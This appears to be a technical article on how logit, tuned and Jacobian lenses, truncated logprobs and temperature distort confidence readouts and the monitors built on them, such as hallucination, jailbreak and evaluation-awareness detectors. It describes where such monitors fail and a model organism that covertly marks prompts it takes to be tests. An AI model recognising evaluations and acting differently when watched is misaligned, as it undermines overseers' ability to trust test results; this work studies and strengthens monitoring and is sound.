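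Belrose and colleagues showed in 2023 that the logit lens's probabilities could be far from the model's own. They averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one was 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token at more than half the layers was often the input token.

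The tuned lens had much less bias, but a lens can have low bias without responding to the text, because it can match the model's average output by always favoring common tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

They also found that a sharper Jacobian readout doesn't necessarily predict the next token better. They measured sharpness by the kurtosis of the readout's logits, which is high when a few values stand far from the rest. Kurtosis was near zero in the first third of the model, rose in the middle, and fell in the last few layers, where the lens's next-token accuracy jumped. Kurtosis doesn't change when all logits are divided by the same number, so the hidden temperature can't explain this pattern.

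Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied one Jacobian lens, fitted to the base model, to successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B. The part of the study that Dalton calls a calibration check tests the lens's final decoding step rather than comparing the lens's confidence with its accuracy. After multiplying an activation by J, Dalton converted the result into token scores in two ways, once with the base model's normalization and unembedding matrix and once with those of the version under study.

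The test used 30 steps of written addition in which the model adds a carried digit, such as "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". The table gives the median rank of the correct next token at layer 23, where 1 is best:

| Model version | Carried digit, own decoder | Carried digit, base decoder | Result, own decoder | Result, base decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Then trained on preferences | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
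| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Dividing every logit by the same temperature can't change their ranks, so temperature doesn't explain the failure before the carried digit. The later versions' decoders no longer fit the base model's lens at that point in the text, although they still fit it just before the result. Dalton chose steps that strongly influenced later reasoning, so the table doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary text.

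Belrose and colleagues had better results transferring a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for chat. With Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, the transferred lens performed nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna. The two studies used different lenses, models and measures, so an overseer should test a transferred lens on the model and positions in question.

Dalton's examples show that the probabilities can mislead even with the base decoder. Just before the result of "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens gave "14" a probability of 36.8% and "15" a probability of 7.5% in the base model, compared with 3.0% and 1.2% in the final version. The text continued with "15". Read as confidence, these numbers would suggest that the base model was about 12 times as sure of the wrong answer as the final version was. But "14" is the subtotal before adding the carried 1, so the lens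 may have picked up an intermediate step. In another example, the lens gave the correct result, "9", a probability of 84.8%, so a high lens probability can be consistent with either an intermediate step or the final answer.

Ranks can also mislead. An independent replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near-tie at the other. But much of both lenses' apparent accuracy came from GPT-2's fixed bias, which correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing the bias worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992.

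One variation of the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J. The Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers in GPT-2 small. However, only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that always favors common tokens can score well on a rank test without detecting anything about the prompt.

The Jacobian lens's poor next-token ranks match Gurnee and colleagues' findings. Its failure on the few tokens after that is harder to explain, because the lens is supposed to capture future words. The replication fitted the lens on far less text, 30 sequences at first and 150 later. More text might not have helped, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only ten prompts for their lens to beat the others at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. The result may not carry over to larger models, and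 the logit lens is known to work reasonably well on GPT-2.

### How far a lens probability can be read as confidence

A lens is better for comparing tokens at one position and layer than for estimating absolute probabilities. At least under RMS normalization, the hidden temperature can't change whether "orange" ranks above "lemon", but it could make the probability of "orange" 5% or 90%. If a token's probability differs between positions, layers or models, the difference could have other causes as well.

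An overseer can check whether one concept is present without using softmax. Gurnee and colleagues take the inner product of the activation with a single token's direction and check whether it exceeds a threshold. This score doesn't depend on the divisor or the other tokens' scores, but it still varies with the activation's length. The threshold has to come from examples because the score isn't a probability.

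A lens probability can still be a useful signal if its users test it against outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested token groups using log-probabilities averaged over layers 24 to 58, and this test doesn't require the probabilities to be calibrated. However, a divisor that varies between prompts can affect the result by changing which prompt scores higher.

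An analyst has to measure a lens probability's calibration directly before using it as confidence in an answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) takes the model's final predicted token, finds its probability at each earlier layer, and compares those probabilities with how often the final prediction is correct, which gives a separate expected calibration error for each layer. The method needs the final prediction, so it can't provide a confidence score before the model has finished computing.

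Reading a lens in the last few layers adds little to what the output already shows, because all three lenses converge there on the model's own prediction. *U-Space* (2026) therefore reads the Jacobian lens two-thirds of the way through each model. But a middle layer may not yet represent an answer in the expected form. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that label news as real or fake by choosing A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than either letter. If A and B had raw probabilities of 0.09% and 0.01% at such a layer, dividing each by their total would give 90% confidence in A.

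The tuned lens comes closest to the model's own scale because it is trained to match the model's final distribution. A tuned-lens probability of 70% estimates the probability the model will assign at its output. If the model is right only half the time when it assigns 70%, an accurate tuned lens will be just as overconfident.

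## What happens when a lens is read or trained on only the top tokens?

People use lenses mainly to compare layers, for example to find the layer where a model settles on an answer. Renormalizing over a few top tokens can spoil that comparison, because it multiplies the probabilities by a different factor at each layer.

Suppose that at an early layer the top token has a probability of 2% and the next nine have 0.2% each. Together they hold 3.8%, so renormalizing over these ten tokens raises the top token to 53%. At a late layer the top token has 70% and the next nine share 25%, and renormalizing raises the top token to 74%. The rise from 2% to 70% then looks like a rise from 53% to 74%. An analyst who treats a model as settled once its top token passes 50% would wrongly conclude that it had settled by the early layer.

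With a layer in between, even the direction of change can be wrong:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, full vocabulary | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| Next nine tokens together | 1.8% | 15% | 25% |
| Retained mass | 3.8% | 25% | 95% |
| Top token, renormalized | 53% | 40% | 74% |
| Full-vocabulary probability that would read as 50% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 47.5% |

The top token's probability over the full vocabulary rises at every step, but its renormalized probability falls from 53% to 40% before it rises. The last row shows why a fixed threshold on renormalized probabilities doesn't work. To pass a 50% threshold, a token needs half the retained mass, which is 25 times as much full-vocabulary probability at the late layer as at the early one.

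Truncation distorts entropy in the same way. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each layer spreads the probability outside its top ten evenly, the full entropy falls from 15.3 bits at the early layer to 2.6 at the late one. The entropy of the renormalized top ten falls only from 2.5 bits to 1.7.

### Why flat layers suffer most

Renormalization divides each retained token's probability by the total for all retained tokens, which is small when the list is short and the distribution is flat. In the example, it multiplies the early probabilities by 26 and the late ones by 1.05. The results show only how likely the listed tokens are relative to each other. At the early layer, the top token is ten times as likely as each of the other nine, so it gets 10/19, or 53%, whether the ten tokens hold 3.8% of the probability or all of it.

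Renormalizing over a short list also sets a minimum for the top token's probability. With ten tokens, the top one gets at least 10%, even if the lens gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With two answer labels the minimum is 50%, so if a model counts as settled once its top label reaches 50%, it would count as settled at every layer.

The layers with the flattest token distributions can be early or in the middle, depending on the model family. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and recorded the entropy at each layer. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long, high plateau and fell near the end. A fixed-length list of top tokens would therefore tend to distort the first layers most in a GPT model and the middle layers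 most in a Llama model. The entropy profiles looked alike within a family when plotted against relative depth, so the most distorted layers may be fairly predictable for a given family.

### Truncation as a way of counting

In Entropy-Lens, Ali and colleagues compute Shannon entropy over the whole vocabulary. They use top-p separately, with a threshold of 0.6, to define which tokens count as candidates at each layer, and then check whether changes in entropy correlate with changes in the number of candidates. The rank correlation was 0.74 and 0.83 in two Llama models and 0.85 and 0.88 in two Gemma models. Neighboring layers also shared many of their candidates. Ali and colleagues therefore interpret a rise in entropy as the model expanding its set of candidates, and a fall as the model narrowing it.

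A candidate count, here the number of tokens needed to reach 60% of the probability, preserves the contrast between layers that is lost in renormalizing. With the evenly spread tail from the example, the early layer needs about 29,000 tokens and the late layer needs one. Renormalizing within these sets would also distort the early layer less than renormalizing its top ten, because the kept tokens hold at least 60% of the probability and the multiplier therefore can't exceed 1.67. The early layer's top token would rise from 2% to 3.3%. The error would be larger at the late layer, where the single kept token would rise from 70% to 100%.

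The correlations are high, but some changes in entropy could still come from the tail alone. At the late layer in the example, the ten listed tokens leave 5% of the probability. The entropy is 2.6 bits with that 5% spread over the other 49,990 tokens, but it would be 1.9 bits if the 5% were split between just two tokens, even though the number of candidates is one in both cases.

Ali and colleagues repeated their analysis with Rényi entropies of several orders to check that their results didn't depend on Shannon entropy. The profiles were stable and the results equivalent across a range of orders that included Shannon entropy, so the results don't depend on one way of weighting the tail. But every order was computed on the full distribution, so the check doesn't show that the profiles would stay the same if only the top 20 tokens were kept. That cut would cap the entropy at 4.32 bits and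 could flatten a high plateau.

*Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit rule for when a model has "settled" on an answer. It compares two language models that answer questions about sensor data, one that writes out its reasoning and one that reasons in six hidden steps. At each step, it converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities over the full vocabulary. A model counts as committed at the first answer token where the top probability reaches 95%. In the plotted example, the written reasoning had low entropy at nearly all of its 140 steps. The hidden steps had an average entropy of about 4.5 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 22 tokens, and the model met the rule at its first answer token. Because the rule applies only to answer tokens, it could not have marked a hidden step as committed, so the evidence for late commitment comes from the entropy of the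 hidden steps.

Chen and colleagues also saved the top 30 probabilities at each step without renormalizing them. Renormalizing would have weakened even a 95% threshold. For example, if the top token had 60% of the probability, the next 29 shared 3%, and hundreds of others shared the remaining 37%, renormalizing would raise the top token to 95.2%.

### Reading only the answer letters

Restricting a lens to a few answer labels is a more severe cut, because the labels may not be among the top tokens. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* compares this kind of readout with one over the full vocabulary. Three models classify news articles as real or fake, answering A or B, before and after GPT-3.5 rewrites the articles. Some rewrites use a neutral or objective style, and others a sensational or emotional one. One confidence measure is the probability of the top token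 in the full vocabulary. The other is the probability of A or B divided by the sum of the two labels' probabilities.

The results for LUN, the largest of the three datasets by number of original articles used for the matched rewrites apart from GossipCop, show both the agreement and its limits. Each cell gives the full-vocabulary figure and then the restricted one:

| Model | ECE on original test articles | Change after neutral rewrites | Change after sensational rewrites |
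|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1.6%, 2.1% | −1.6, +0.7 points | +31.6, +34.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0%, 9.6% | +10.0, +11.7 points | +40.4, +37.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8%, 10.1% | +7.8, +10.2 points | +26.2, +30.5 points |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the two measures differed by at most about 5 points on the large effects. Under either measure, sensational rewrites raised the calibration error by at least 21 points, while neutral rewrites never raised it by more than 12. The main finding, that sensational style causes most of the increase in calibration error, doesn't depend on the denominator.

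Smaller effects depend on the measure. Neutral rewriting appears to improve LLaMA's calibration slightly by one measure and worsen it by the other, and the study draws no conclusion from the sign. A difference of 5 points can also be large in relative terms. Mistral's error on the original articles more than doubles, from 4.8% to 10.1%, when the readout includes only the two letters.

This comparison covers only the final layer, where a model that follows the prompt gives most of its probability to A and B. The study uses the full-vocabulary measure to describe what happens inside the network. By that measure, accuracy is near zero until about layer 22 of 32, because the top token usually isn't an answer letter. Confidence then overshoots accuracy, and the last layers lower it.

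A readout restricted to A and B always picks one of them, so a layer with no information about the answer would still be right about half the time on a balanced set, with a confidence of at least 50%. The restricted curve would therefore show a choice between two answers from the start, even though an answer appears in the full-vocabulary curve only at layer 22. We can't infer from agreement at the final layer that the later overshoot and correction would look the same under both measures.

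### Adding up groups of tokens

Some analysts care less about which token leads than about how much probability goes to a topic. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses such a score. Its model, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, puts a section sign in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test. The researchers try to predict the sign from earlier activations, using the Jacobian lens. For a group of tokens G, the score is

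S(G) = log Σ p(v), with the sum running over the tokens in G.

They compute the score for words related to evaluation, words related to deployment and a set of control words. They then use the raw score, subtract the control score from it, or subtract the deployment score from the evaluation score.

Renormalization would affect these versions differently. If every token in the groups is on the list, dividing by the retained mass a adds −log a to each score. In the opening example, this is 3.27 (in natural logarithms) at the early layer and 0.05 at the late layer. An average over layers would therefore partly measure how flat the layers' token distributions were.

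The added term can also change which prompt scores higher. Suppose evaluation words have 2% of the probability on one prompt and 1% on another, and the top tokens hold 80% of the probability on the first prompt and 20% on the second. After renormalizing, the evaluation words have 2.5% on the first prompt and 5% on the second, so a detector that uses only this score would rank the second prompt higher.

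Subtracting one group's score from another's removes the problem, because the −log a in both cancels. The difference also doesn't depend on the softmax denominator, but it still changes with temperature.

Truncation is harder to repair. Suppose ten evaluation words have a probability of 0.1% each at the early layer, and ten deployment words have 0.05% each. The evaluation words have twice the total probability, but the lowest entry in the top ten is 0.2%, so none of the 20 words makes the list. Both sums are therefore zero after truncation, and the difference between their logarithms is undefined. If one evaluation word made the list and no deployment word did, the difference would be infinite. An analyst could replace zeros with a small number, but in this second case, changing that number from one in a million to one in a billion would change the score by 6.9.

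The best readout in the study was the difference between evaluation and deployment words, computed from an expanded word list just before the model began to reason. Its median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.717, with a range from 0.516 to 0.821. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that produced the sign scores higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance level. Another readout reached a median of 0.531, but it used a different word list, so the gap can't be attributed to subtraction alone. The 0.717 is also somewhat inflated because it is the best result from 22 readouts.

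### Training a lens on a short list

Reading only a lens's top tokens does not change the lens, so anyone with the activations can still recompute the full distribution, but training it on only the top tokens produces a different lens.

A lens is usually trained to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's, which requires a score for every token in the vocabulary, at every position and for every lens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniLens, a system that can avoid computing most of these scores. One version keeps only the k tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities, renormalizes both distributions over them and computes the divergence between the results.

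To see what this leaves out, let a be the probability that the model gives to the listed tokens and b the probability that the lens gives them. The full divergence splits into three parts:

KL = [a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))] + a × KL(list) + (1 − a) × KL(tail).

The part in square brackets measures how far off the lens's total probability for the list is. KL(list) compares the renormalized distributions on the list, and KL(tail) does the same for the other tokens. The top-k objective keeps only KL(list).

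Suppose the model gives its top two tokens 60% and 30%, and the tail of all other tokens 10%. A lens that gives the same two tokens 6% and 3%, and the tail 91%, keeps the 2-to-1 ratio between them, so its top-2 loss is zero. But its full divergence is at least 1.85 nats, and over the whole vocabulary it gives the model's top token 6% instead of 60%.

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared the objectives on GPT-2 small, with one lens per layer. Whatever the training objective, they evaluated the lenses by their full KL divergence from the model, in nats:

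| Training objective | Final layer | Average of 12 layers | First four layers | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 | 16.3 GB |
| Top 256, renormalized | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 | 4.7 GB |
| Top 1,024, renormalized | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 | 5.0 GB |
| Top 256 plus 256 sampled from the tail | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 | 8.2 GB |
| 512 sampled, no fixed list | 0.194 | 0.879 | 1.334 | 8.2 GB |

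With 256 tokens, training on the renormalized objective used 71% less memory and ran 1.6 times as fast. The divergence at the final layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. This increase is about as large as the variation between three training runs of a standard tuned lens, which ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. In the first four layers, the divergence rose from 1.02 to 1.89, far more than any variation between runs.

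Training on only the top tokens also made the rankings worse. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared how their lenses and a standard tuned lens ranked the top 100 tokens in the first four layers. The rank correlation was 0.34 for lenses trained on the full vocabulary and −0.08 for those trained on the top 512 tokens, whose order was, if anything, slightly reversed relative to the tuned lens.

A likely reason for the difference between layers is that early lenses have more to learn. OmniLens starts every lens as a plain logit lens, which already gives the tail roughly the right probability near the end of the network. At an early layer, the tail probability can be far off, and the renormalized objective provides no signal to correct it. An early lens may also put most of its probability outside the model's top 256 tokens, where the objective doesn't measure it.

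Longer lists helped only gradually. With 1,024 tokens in the list, the early divergence was still 39% above the full-vocabulary result, and training ran at less than half the speed of the full objective. The memory saving also depends on the model. For a set of 194 lenses on LLaMA-3-8B, with texts of 2,048 tokens, the top-k objective reduced peak memory from 31.9 GB to 25.7 GB (19%). That was still enough for the top-k objective to handle texts of 4,096 tokens, where the full objective ran out of memory.

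### The sampled-tail correction

OmniLens has another objective that restores the missing parts without scoring every term. It works in three steps:

1. For the listed tokens, it computes their exact contribution to the full divergence, using the lens's actual probabilities instead of renormalized ones.
2. For the tail, it draws a few hundred tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, averages the log ratio between model and lens over them, and multiplies the average by the missing mass.
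3. It computes the softmax denominator exactly, one block of the vocabulary at a time, so that it never has to store all the scores at once.

If the listed tokens hold 95% of the probability, the sampled average gets a weight of 0.05. Any one estimate can be too high or too low, but its expected value equals the full divergence, and its expected gradient equals the exact gradient. In a test with an artificial vocabulary of 200 tokens, the average gradient over 4,000 samples was within 0.2% of the exact one, while the gradient of the renormalized objective was off by 63%. This is only one synthetic case, but it shows that renormalizing can substantially change the direction of training.

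On GPT-2, the correction reduced early-layer divergence from 1.89 to 1.06, close to the 1.02 of full training, while using half the memory. Its final-layer result of 0.067 was the worst among the objectives that use a list, though repeated runs of a version with 512 listed and 512 sampled tokens ranged from 0.045 to 0.067. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest the renormalized objective when memory is tight and the later layers matter most, and the sampled tail for comparing lenses throughout a network.

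Sampling without a fixed list did much worse, even though it also gives the right gradient on average. Keeping the most likely tokens exact removes the largest source of noise. Without the list, final-layer divergence was 0.194 with 512 samples and rose to 1.073 with 1,536. Pettyjohn and colleagues attribute the increase to unstable training under their fixed settings, not to the larger sample itself.

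### Renormalization or a tail bucket

Fitting a lens is a form of distillation, in which a student (here the lens) learns to match the probabilities of a teacher (here the model's output). The tail bucket, a method from distillation research, takes less compute than sampling. It puts all the missing probability mass into one extra category. In the formula above, it keeps the part in square brackets and the comparison on the list, and drops only KL(tail). The lens that gave 6% and 3% instead of 60% and 30% would have a loss of 1.85 nats under this objective, not zero. But the loss is the same whether the lens concentrates its tail on a few tokens or spreads it over thousands.

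The choice affects how certain the student ends up. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) first covers the case without truncation. When a student has finished training on the same KL divergence that trained lenses use, its average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. If the teacher's average entropy is 2 nats and the remaining divergence is 0.5 nats, the student's average entropy is 2.5 nats. A student that can't fully match its teacher is therefore less certain on average.

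They then trained a small artificial student, a single linear layer with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, on top-k versions of the objective. When the list held the student's own top tokens, renormalizing left the student's entropy roughly the same for every k, at least early in training. With a tail bucket, entropy increased as the list got shorter. When the list held the teacher's top tokens instead, the pattern early in training reversed.

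The result for tokens selected by the student also appeared in a real language model. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the model that also saw feedback on the task. Shorter lists again raised the student's entropy with a tail bucket and made little difference with renormalization, though each setting had only one run. Accuracy varied by a few percentage points among the runs whose entropy didn't collapse, so apparent certainty can change without a comparable change in performance.

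OmniLens selects the teacher's top tokens, so the reversed pattern is the relevant one, and it suggests that a renormalized lens's entropy could depend on k. We can't safely predict by how much, because the artificial student doesn't start as a working logit lens and can freely sharpen or flatten its output by scaling its weights, whereas the model's fixed normalization step cancels most of any such scaling in a lens. The KL figures for OmniLens also don't show whether it is too certain or too uncertain, since either could put it 1.89 nats from the model. Comparing OmniLens's average entropy at each layer with that of a lens trained on the full vocabulary would distinguish the two.

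## What happens to monitors that act on confidence?

A monitor that acts on confidence computes a score for each answer or prompt and flags the case if the score crosses a threshold. Truncation and temperature can change the score, and therefore which cases the monitor flags, even when the model stays the same. A detector can still work well on truncated probabilities if its developers trained it on them. But it then fits one model, one length of probability list and one set of decoding options, and few studies have checked what happens when any of these changes.

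### Monitors that read output logprobs

HALT, a detector trained by Shapiro and colleagues, treats each answer as a time series. For each token, it takes the top 20 raw logprobs and five features computed from them, including the entropy of the renormalized list. A small recurrent network processes this series forwards and backwards, carrying information from one position to the next. The score comes from the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly, because a hallucination is often confined to a few words, such as an invented name.

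The probabilities from the raw logprobs add up to the retained mass, so the network can in principle learn from them how much probability is missing. The renormalized entropy hides that amount, and neither input shows how the missing probability was spread.

Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses from four kinds of task and tested it on ten, including mathematics and code. They took existing responses from many sources and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B to get its logprobs. Their main score is macro-F1. F1 for hallucinations combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations that are flagged, and macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for faithful responses.

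| Detector | Overall macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same label for every response | 32.7 |
| Average entropy of the renormalized top 20 | 32.9 |
| Perplexity | 34.0 |
| Best classifier using whole-answer averages | 43.0 |
| Lettuce, a text classifier about 30 times HALT's size | 64.0 |
| HALT | 67.0 |

Used alone, the renormalized entropy was almost useless. On algorithmic problems, where 32% of the responses contained hallucinations, it scored 24.2, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every response. Its threshold came from a validation set that pooled all the tasks, and that threshold evidently didn't suit algorithmic problems.

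But truncation can't be the main cause, because perplexity, which truncation doesn't distort, did about as badly. The averaging is a more likely cause, because it hides when the uncertainty occurred. Every network that read the logprobs in sequence scored at least 55. HALT also depended little on the renormalized entropy, which raised its score by 0.3 points when Shapiro and colleagues added it after three other features. With the raw logprobs alone, HALT scored 61.6.

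Moslonka and Garnier add up −p log p for the listed tokens, using raw rather than renormalized probabilities, and average the result over the answer. This partial sum can't exceed the full entropy. If the m unlisted tokens have total probability ε, the sum leaves out at most ε log(m/ε).

In their setup, the list has 15 tokens and the sampler can draw from 50, so they set m to 35. With 1% of the probability missing, this gives a bound of 0.12 bits. But the logprobs are raw, so the missing 1% can be spread over the whole vocabulary. Mistral-Small, one of the models they tested, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which raises the bound to 0.24 bits.

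Unlike a renormalized entropy, a partial sum can be close to zero when the model is as uncertain as it can be. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the 15 listed terms add up to only 0.005 bits, almost the same as if the model were certain.

Another option is to put the missing mass into a tail bucket. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (Kaltchenko, 2025) did this to find errors in GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned mathematics. Merging the unlisted tokens into one category can only lower the entropy, so the result is again a lower bound. In the earlier decomposition, this bound includes h(ε), the uncertainty over whether the token is in the list, and omits only the uncertainty within the tail.

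The table shows the earlier positions A and B under all three treatments. At A, one token has half the probability and 49,999 others share the rest. At B, three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Entropy in bits, 20 tokens listed | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 8.80 | 1.30 |
| Renormalized | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| Partial sum | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Tail bucket | 1.00 | 1.30 |

All three make A look more certain than B, though the tail bucket comes closest to the right order. A monitor that flagged everything above 1.2 bits would catch B and miss A with all three.

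Moslonka and Garnier tested their score on four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the plain average reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. They also trained a version with two learned weights for each rank in the list, one for that rank's average contribution over the answer and one for its highest. This version reached 0.82 to 0.86. Without retraining, it scored 0.65 to 0.73 on another set of questions, and 0.82 to 0.94 at detecting when a model had answered without the relevant pages of a financial report. The financial report test used 50 questions about a single report.

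Kaltchenko's test was smaller and had no numerical score. GPT-4o transcribed 12 pages at three resolutions. A program averaged the entropy over every run of ten tokens and highlighted the three runs with the highest averages on each page. Three annotators found that the highlighted runs included nearly all the misread symbols in multi-line equations, but some of the runs were false alarms.

This method ranks passages within a page, so a change in scores that preserves their order doesn't affect which ones the program highlights. For the same reason, the program highlights three passages on every page, whether the page is perfect or very bad. Kaltchenko increased the list length for the next request whenever the tail held more than 10% of the probability. A longer list raises the tail-bucket entropy, so scores from different requests aren't strictly comparable.

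PRO, an estimator by Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, truncates a list of whole answers instead of tokens. It takes ten answers from a model and keeps those with a probability of at least α, so the number kept, K, adapts to the question. Its score is

PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p_K),

where pᵢ is the probability of a kept answer and p_K is the smallest of these. If the list holds the most likely answers, every other answer has a probability of at most p_K and therefore a surprise of at least −log p_K. Giving all the missing probability this minimum surprise produces a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers.

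The score also depends on how the software searches for answers. In one published example, Gemma-7B gives John Quincy Adams as the sixth US president with a probability of 45.5%, and the same string appears three times among the ten answers. PRO counts it each time, which gives a score of 0.40 nats, while counting it once would give 1.36 nats. Both are valid lower bounds if the list holds the most likely answers, but a search that returned fewer duplicates would make the model look less certain.

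Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, PRO had an average AUC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the single most likely answer. Its developers chose α separately for each combination, using 100 validation questions, and the best value ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. For Gemma-7B, it was 0.30 on TriviaQA, 0.50 on science questions and 0.05 on questions from web searches. They suggest 0.4 when no validation data exist, but the 0.739 average comes from the tuned values.

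### Monitors that read inner layers

A monitor with access to a model's activations can compute entropy over the whole vocabulary. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses three entropies from every layer to detect hallucinations. It computes them by applying the logit lens to the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens; the output of the feed-forward step, which processes each position separately; and the running activation that combines the two. A small classifier turns these entropies, 84 in a model with 28 layers, into a score.

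They tested three models on four question-answering datasets, with a balanced sample of 10,000 examples from each. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 and exceeded that of the strongest earlier detector in all 12 combinations, by 12 points on average. The three entropies also carried different information. A simple linear classifier averaged 0.814 with the running activation alone and 0.878 with all three.

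These entropies are computed over the full vocabulary, but the lens's hidden temperature puts them on a different scale from the model's own confidence. The classifier can work without calibrated probabilities because it can learn the usual scale at each layer from labeled examples, but that scale has to be the same in training and in use. Storing only the top 20 lens tokens and renormalizing them would limit every entropy to 4.32 bits, so the developers would have to retrain the classifier.

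In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) try to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They apply the logit lens at eight layers and record the entropy at each token of the prompt. Their main scores measure the trend in entropy over the prompt. Monotonicity is the share of steps between neighboring tokens at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how consistently entropy rises or falls across the prompt.

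The table gives AUCs for a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Score and comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, ordinary harmless prompts | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Average entropy, one pair of datasets | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Monotonicity, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

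The last row is below chance, so the harmless look-alikes tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether its intent is harmful. They present the signal as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They didn't check whether the harmful prompts worked on the models.

The trend scores varied less between models than average entropy did. Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the entropies, so differences in scale, such as doubling every entropy, don't affect it. Truncation can still affect it by reversing the order of two entropies, as it does for A and B, and enough reversals would change the trend.

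### Monitors that compare several answers

A monitor can compute semantic entropy without token probabilities. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and one bit if they split evenly between two meanings.

Truncation affects monitors that compare the text of sampled answers, even though they don't use logprobs. A truncated decoder can't produce an answer that requires a discarded token, so truncation removes some of the disagreement before the monitor compares the answers.

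Small cuts add up over a long answer. Suppose truncation retains 99% of the probability at each of 200 steps. The chance that truncation would have kept every token in an untruncated sample is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 97% retained at each step, the chance falls to 0.2%.

Renormalization compensates by dividing the raw probability of each remaining text by the retained mass at every step. In the 99% example, this makes every remaining text about 7.5 times as likely.

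Most unusual tokens change the wording and not the meaning, so the 87% doesn't measure how much disagreement is lost. Some lead to nonsense, which would count as disagreement without indicating doubt about the answer, so removing those samples could make semantic entropy more useful. The loss is serious when truncation discards a token that would have begun a different answer.

Suppose one token decides the answer, and the model gives the three options 80%, 15% and 5%. Ten untruncated samples would all agree about 11% of the time. A temperature of 0.6 raises the leading option to 93%. Top-p at 0.9 then removes the other two, because the leading option passes the threshold alone, so all ten samples always agree. The model gave 20% to other answers, but the semantic entropy estimated from these samples is always zero, and would still be zero with a hundred samples.

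In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) used these two settings to measure semantic entropy on clinical exam questions. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, sampled ten responses to each question, and grouped the responses by the option chosen. They then repeated the experiment at a temperature of 1.0.

For most models, the change had little effect on accuracy rankings or on how well semantic entropy performed, but DeepSeek-R1-70B became less accurate and less well calibrated. At 1.0, its expected calibration error was the highest of the ten models, at 11.9%, but it was also the best at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.90. A monitor with a fixed threshold depends on the confidence values themselves as well as on their ranking.

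Testoni and Calixto don't establish why this model declined. Its long chain of reasoning before each answer may contribute, because it gives a stray token more chances to cause an error. But length can't be the whole explanation, since s1.1-32B also reasons at length and had the highest accuracy of the ten models at a temperature of 1.0 (83.7%).

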